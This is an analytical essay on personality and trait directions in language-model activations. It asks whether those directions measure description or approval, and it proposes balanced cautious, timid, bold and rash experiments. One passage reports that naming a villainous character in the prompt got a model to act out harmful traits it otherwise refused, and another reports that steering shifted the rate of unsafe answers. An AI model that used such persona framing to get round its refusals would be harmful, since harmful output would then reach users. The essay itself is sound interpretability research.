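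One could therefore read the model's two main axes as two kinds of goodness. One could also rotate them, as Saucier and colleagues argued about a similar proposal. A line midway between them would run from cold and ignorant to warm and knowledgeable, which is general evaluation. The line at right angles to it would run from cold but knowledgeable to warm but ignorant, which is closer to description. Since the components are uncorrelated, each line would account for (37 + 22) / 2 = 29.5% of the variance. General evaluation would be a large part of the model's trait space but not its strongest axis, as it was for people in the adjective studies.

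Geng and colleagues also checked whether one common direction dominates all 385, and found an average cosine of only .003. This can't rule out a shared evaluative component, because the order of each scale's poles is arbitrary. For example, cruel–kind ends at its desirable pole, while warm–cold ends at its undesirable one. An evaluative component would therefore have opposite signs in different directions and cancel out in the average. A better check would first reorder the scales so that each ends at its more desirable pole. Anyone with desirability ratings for the poles could do this using the data the researchers have released.

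The first component may partly reflect an answer's writing style. It includes a scale from small to big vocabulary, and educated prose would score high on several of its other scales. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they applied the directions to film and television dialogue. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined, although people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off.

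When the prompt named only the trait, the model often declined to act out the harmful pole of a scale. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had fewer than ten usable answers at that pole. After the researchers added a character to the prompt, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning", no scale had fewer than ten. On the 220 scales that every method could measure, the match with human ratings rose from .635 to .775.

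A named character has more than one trait. The characters whom people rate as most cunning probably include many villains, so a direction for cunning may also pick up villainy. Geng and colleagues tried to keep evaluation out of the questions by asking for scenarios in which neither response would be more ethical or imply greater competence. That stops a scenario from favouring one pole, but a villain can still give a cruel answer to it.

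The study covers one model and includes no steering, so it doesn't show that Qwen's behaviour depends on these directions.

### Whether Big Five directions overlap

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, extracted one direction per Big Five trait from answers that a dataset labelled high or low. These are the cosines between them, with neuroticism reversed so that every direction points to the desirable end:

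| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .33 | .25 | .55 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | | .04 | .41 | .33 |
| Extraversion | | | .46 | .68 |
| Emotional stability | | | | .48 |

All ten cosines are positive, with an average of .39, as expected if the directions share an evaluative part. But they range from .04 to .68, so evaluation can't be the whole explanation. Openness and extraversion probably also share some descriptive content, such as enthusiasm for new things. Conscientiousness and extraversion may look unrelated because opposed descriptions cancel a shared evaluation, as happened with warmth and thoroughness in Peabody and Goldberg's data.

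Bhandari and colleagues then set the five directions at right angles to one another. This weakened steering substantially, though they give no figure, so they separated only the pairs that overlapped by more than .5. They think the traits share meaning that the model needs to write coherently. Another possibility is that evaluative content had produced part of the steering effect. In one of their examples, steering towards low conscientiousness produced an answer containing a complaint that essays are stupid, a prediction of failure and a plea for sleep. A judge would rightly call this undisciplined, but it is also miserable and badly written.

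The fluency scores suggest that this was not an isolated case. Across five models and five traits, fluency was lower after steering towards the undesirable end than the desirable end in 18 of 25 comparisons, including all five for Llama-3-8B. The directions may contain a general difference between good and bad answers. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate moral and grammatical goodness, although OpenAI's embeddings separated morality from economic value. The fluency scores need some caution because the fluency-scoring prompt that Bhandari and colleagues print is about the trait instead, perhaps because of a copying error.

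Feng and colleagues provide evidence against a large shared evaluative part. They kept the "outgoing" direction at a fixed strength and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. The agreeableness score rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86, a smaller increase than a large shared part should have produced.

They also measured how often a steered model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The unsteered rate was 25.3%, and these are the changes in percentage points for six of the ten directions:

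| | Favourable or mild word | Unfavourable word |
|---|---|---|
| Less restrained | inventive +4.5, outgoing +1.2 | careless +3.8 |
| More restrained | consistent −4.8, solitary −1.3 | nervous −4.2 |

The changes follow the restraint a word describes, whether the word praises or criticizes it. A balanced set is meant to detect this pattern, but Feng and colleagues did not design the comparison that way, and the grouping here is after the fact. All the changes are also smaller than five points. The other four directions changed the rate by 1.2 points or less, partly because "dependable", "calm" and "compassionate" were already near the top of their scales before steering.

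In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find a direction that predicts the characters' scores on each of five traits. The five directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so they overlapped little. Regression may explain much of this, because it keeps only enough to predict the score, whereas subtracting one group of answers from another keeps every difference between them. Each trait also had at most 41 distinct scores, while each direction had thousands of coordinates, so very different directions could fit the scores equally well.

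Frising and Balcells tested the directions on adjectives with known positive or negative loadings on each trait, and the directions separated the two groups cleanly. Those adjectives almost certainly differ in desirability too, because each Big Five factor has a good end and a bad end. In the comparable list in *LMLPA*, most pairs contrast a desirable quality with an undesirable one, such as energetic–unenergetic and fair–unfair, and only a few, such as emotional–unemotional, are close to equal in desirability. A direction that represented only desirability would therefore also pass this test.

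Their steering test has the same weakness. The model chose five statements out of ten, and the outgoing ones, such as "I know how to captivate people", were more flattering than "I have little to say". Testing whether the conscientiousness direction also separates "kind" from "cruel" would help to tell the explanations apart. If it does, the direction contains evaluation. If it separates only words about order and effort, the near-right angles mean what they appear to mean.

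### The ends of the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues extracted directions for 275 roles and 240 traits in three models. They define the *Assistant Axis* as the model's average activation in its default character minus its average activation over all the roles it can play. In Qwen 3 32B, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lie towards the Assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lie towards the other end. The traits at the two ends seem to differ both in what they describe and in how much approval they express.

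A related list shows more. For each model, Lu and colleagues name the five traits most similar to the default Assistant and the five least similar. Sorting some of them by evaluation gives this:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Most like the Assistant | calm, methodical, patient, generous | none |
| Least like the Assistant | poetic, romantic | petty, flippant, disorganized |

The compliments in the bottom row suggest that the difference is partly descriptive, between a steady, orderly manner and an expressive one, but the empty cell leaves this uncertain. The descriptive reading would be much stronger if "pedantic" and "bland" were also close to the Assistant. If they were far from it, the axis would mostly separate good assistants from bad ones.

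Other results in the paper are also evidence that the axis is not purely evaluative. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, though demon leads to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues steered base models, which have had no training as assistants, towards the Assistant end. The models' self-descriptions became friendlier and kinder, but Gemma's also became less energetic and enthusiastic, and Llama's less creative and curious. A direction for general approval would have increased all of these traits.

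Approval by the standards of a particular job is harder to rule out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined 17 traits that matter in a clinician. For 16 of them, whether the trait came naturally to the models matched whether experts considered it desirable. Developers train a model to be good at its job, so an axis that measures closeness to its default character will tend to measure job performance too. The standards for an assistant may also differ from those for a person, so that poetry and romance count as faults in an assistant even if they are virtues in a person.

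### A balanced design for trait directions

Searches of preprints found no study that applies a balanced set to trait directions, though one may exist elsewhere. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a closely related approach. It recommends splitting a two-item contrast into the axes it may carry and injecting each one separately to see its effect. It adds that averaging over baselines that share the intended axis cancels the other axes.

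To study caution, a researcher would write prompts that ask a model to be cautious, timid, bold or rash, and use the same questions with all four. A suitable question could reasonably be answered with either restraint or risk, such as whether to leave a steady job for a friend's new company. A question about storing petrol would be unsuitable because the cautious answer is also the correct one.

The two directions to compare are

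cautious − bold

timid − rash

If the model represents restraint in the same way whether or not it is admirable, these two differences should point in similar directions. They share no answers, so chance variation in one can't make it resemble the other. By contrast, cautious − rash and cautious − timid would look somewhat alike just because both contain the same cautious answers.

A cosine well below 1 may still indicate a good match. When Geng and colleagues extracted the same trait from different pairs of characters, the directions had a median similarity of only .595. The researcher can find a realistic upper limit by extracting cautious − bold twice, from separate halves of the questions, and comparing the two directions. Comparing with directions for an unrelated trait, such as talkativeness, gives a lower limit.

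A high cosine is still not enough. If restraint is more desirable than boldness in an assistant, both directions will contain some evaluation and will resemble each other for that reason. Suppose each direction consists of a shared descriptive part, a shared evaluative part and a part of its own, all at right angles, with these invented lengths:

| | Description | Evaluation | Own part | Cosine | Cosine without evaluation |
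|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 3 | 1 | 4 | .38 | .36 |
| Model Q | 0 | 3 | 4 | .36 | 0 |

The two models look the same until the researcher removes the evaluative part, after which model Q's directions have nothing in common. Removing it requires an evaluative direction from other answers, such as the average of generous − extravagant and thrifty − stingy. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an alternative, a good–bad axis built from ten pairs of opposites such as great and terrible. Such an axis might also contain grammatical or other kinds of goodness, so it would be sensible to try both methods.

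#### Training a classifier

As a second test, the researcher can train a classifier to tell cautious answers from bold ones by their activations, then apply it to timid and rash answers. If it ranks timid answers as more cautious than rash ones, it has learned something about restraint that doesn't depend on approval. Ranking is safer than counting correct labels, because timid and rash answers may both fall on the same side of the classifier's dividing line. The test should use new questions, and a second classifier trained only on the text would show whether the activations add anything.

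Training a classifier on the confounded pair, cautious and rash, is also useful. The classifier can then sort timid and bold answers. Peabody gave his judges much the same task in 1967.

A direction that detects a trait in text may not work for steering the model. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosine similarities of .01 to .09 between the directions that detect a value in text and those that steer it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A classifier can use information that has little influence on what the model writes next.

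#### Steering and judging

The last test is to add cautious − bold to the activations of a model with no trait prompt, and to repeat this with timid − rash. Some judges rate how far each answer holds back from risk, and other judges rate how much they approve of it. The results of the three tests could then point to a descriptive trait, an evaluative one or neither:

| | Descriptive | Evaluative | Neither |
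|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | stays high without evaluation | high, but drops once evaluation is removed | no higher than for unrelated traits |
| Classifier trained on cautious and rash | puts timid with cautious | puts bold with cautious | sorts them at random |
| Steering with either direction | changes restraint much more than approval | changes approval much more than restraint | changes neither, or ruins the text |

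Mixed results are likely. If each direction changes restraint but the two have little in common, the model may represent admirable and foolish restraint separately, in which case "caution" would not be a single trait in the model. If steering changes both restraint and approval, the prompts may be unbalanced, or the judges may prefer careful answers to those questions.

The reverse of a trait direction needs its own test. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that steering towards a trait and away from it had consistently unequal effects, and suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on one line. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines neutral prompts alongside positive and negative ones. Neutral prompts would show whether cautious and bold answers lie on opposite sides of the model's ordinary answers.

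#### Refusals and biased judges

Refusals could distort the comparison because they mainly affect the unflattering prompts. Suppose 30% of the answers to the "rash" prompt are refusals. The second direction then becomes

0.7 × (timid − rash) + 0.3 × (timid − refusal)

Refusing is a way of holding back, so the last part may have little to do with restraint, or may even point away from it. The two directions could then look unrelated even in a model with a consistent trait of caution.

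Discarding the refusals would also make the direction partly reflect subject matter, because the remaining rash answers would come mostly from harmless questions, while the timid answers would come from all of the questions. It is safer to drop a question from all four conditions if the model refuses it in any of them. Giving the model a fictional character would reduce refusals, but the characters would have to be balanced too, with likeable people who are timid or rash as well as villains who are cautious or bold.

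Refusal does not reliably show that a trait is undesirable. In Feng and colleagues' work, the direction for "self-interested" raised that trait's score only from 7.7 to 12.6, while the direction for "careless" raised its score by 81 points. Both words are criticisms, but training seems to have made the model much more resistant to the first.

A biased judge can create an evaluative result or hide one. If a judge rates an answer as rash only because it rates the answer as bad, steering that merely made answers worse would appear to have changed restraint. The risk is greater when one model does several jobs. *Persona Vectors in Games* warns of circularity because GPT-4.1-mini both rated the traits and judged the games. If the same judge selects the answers that define a direction and later scores the steering, its bias will affect both steps and look like confirmation.

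Agreement with human raters helps validate a model judge, but only on the question the raters were asked. Feng and colleagues compared two model judges with three human experts on 200 answers, and both judges correlated with the experts at .91 on average. The experts and judges rated how strongly each answer showed a trait. They could agree this well even if both tended to see bad answers as careless.

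Researchers could test the judge directly on answers that people have written to be cautious, timid, bold or rash. An unbiased judge should give the cautious and timid answers similar scores for restraint, even if it gives the cautious ones much higher scores for approval. If its restraint scores fall whenever its approval scores fall, researchers can measure that error before steering the model. Counting concrete acts, such as whether the answer recommends the riskier option, would make this error less likely.

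#### Comparing two models

None of this yet shows that one model is more cautious than another, since their activations have different coordinates. Each model's own answers could serve as a ruler:

position = (default − bold) · (cautious − bold) / |cautious − bold|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The position is 0 if the model's ordinary answers match its bold ones along this ruler, and 1 if they match its cautious ones. A second ruler runs from rash to timid. If one model is closer than another to the restrained end of both rulers (cautious on the first, timid on the second), it is probably more cautious in the descriptive sense.

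However, the rulers may differ in length. If a model's answers are only mildly bold when it is prompted to be bold, the bold end of its ruler is close to its ordinary answers, and the model looks bolder than it is. Human ratings of how much restraint each model shows in the four kinds of answers would reveal this and put both rulers on a common scale of behaviour.
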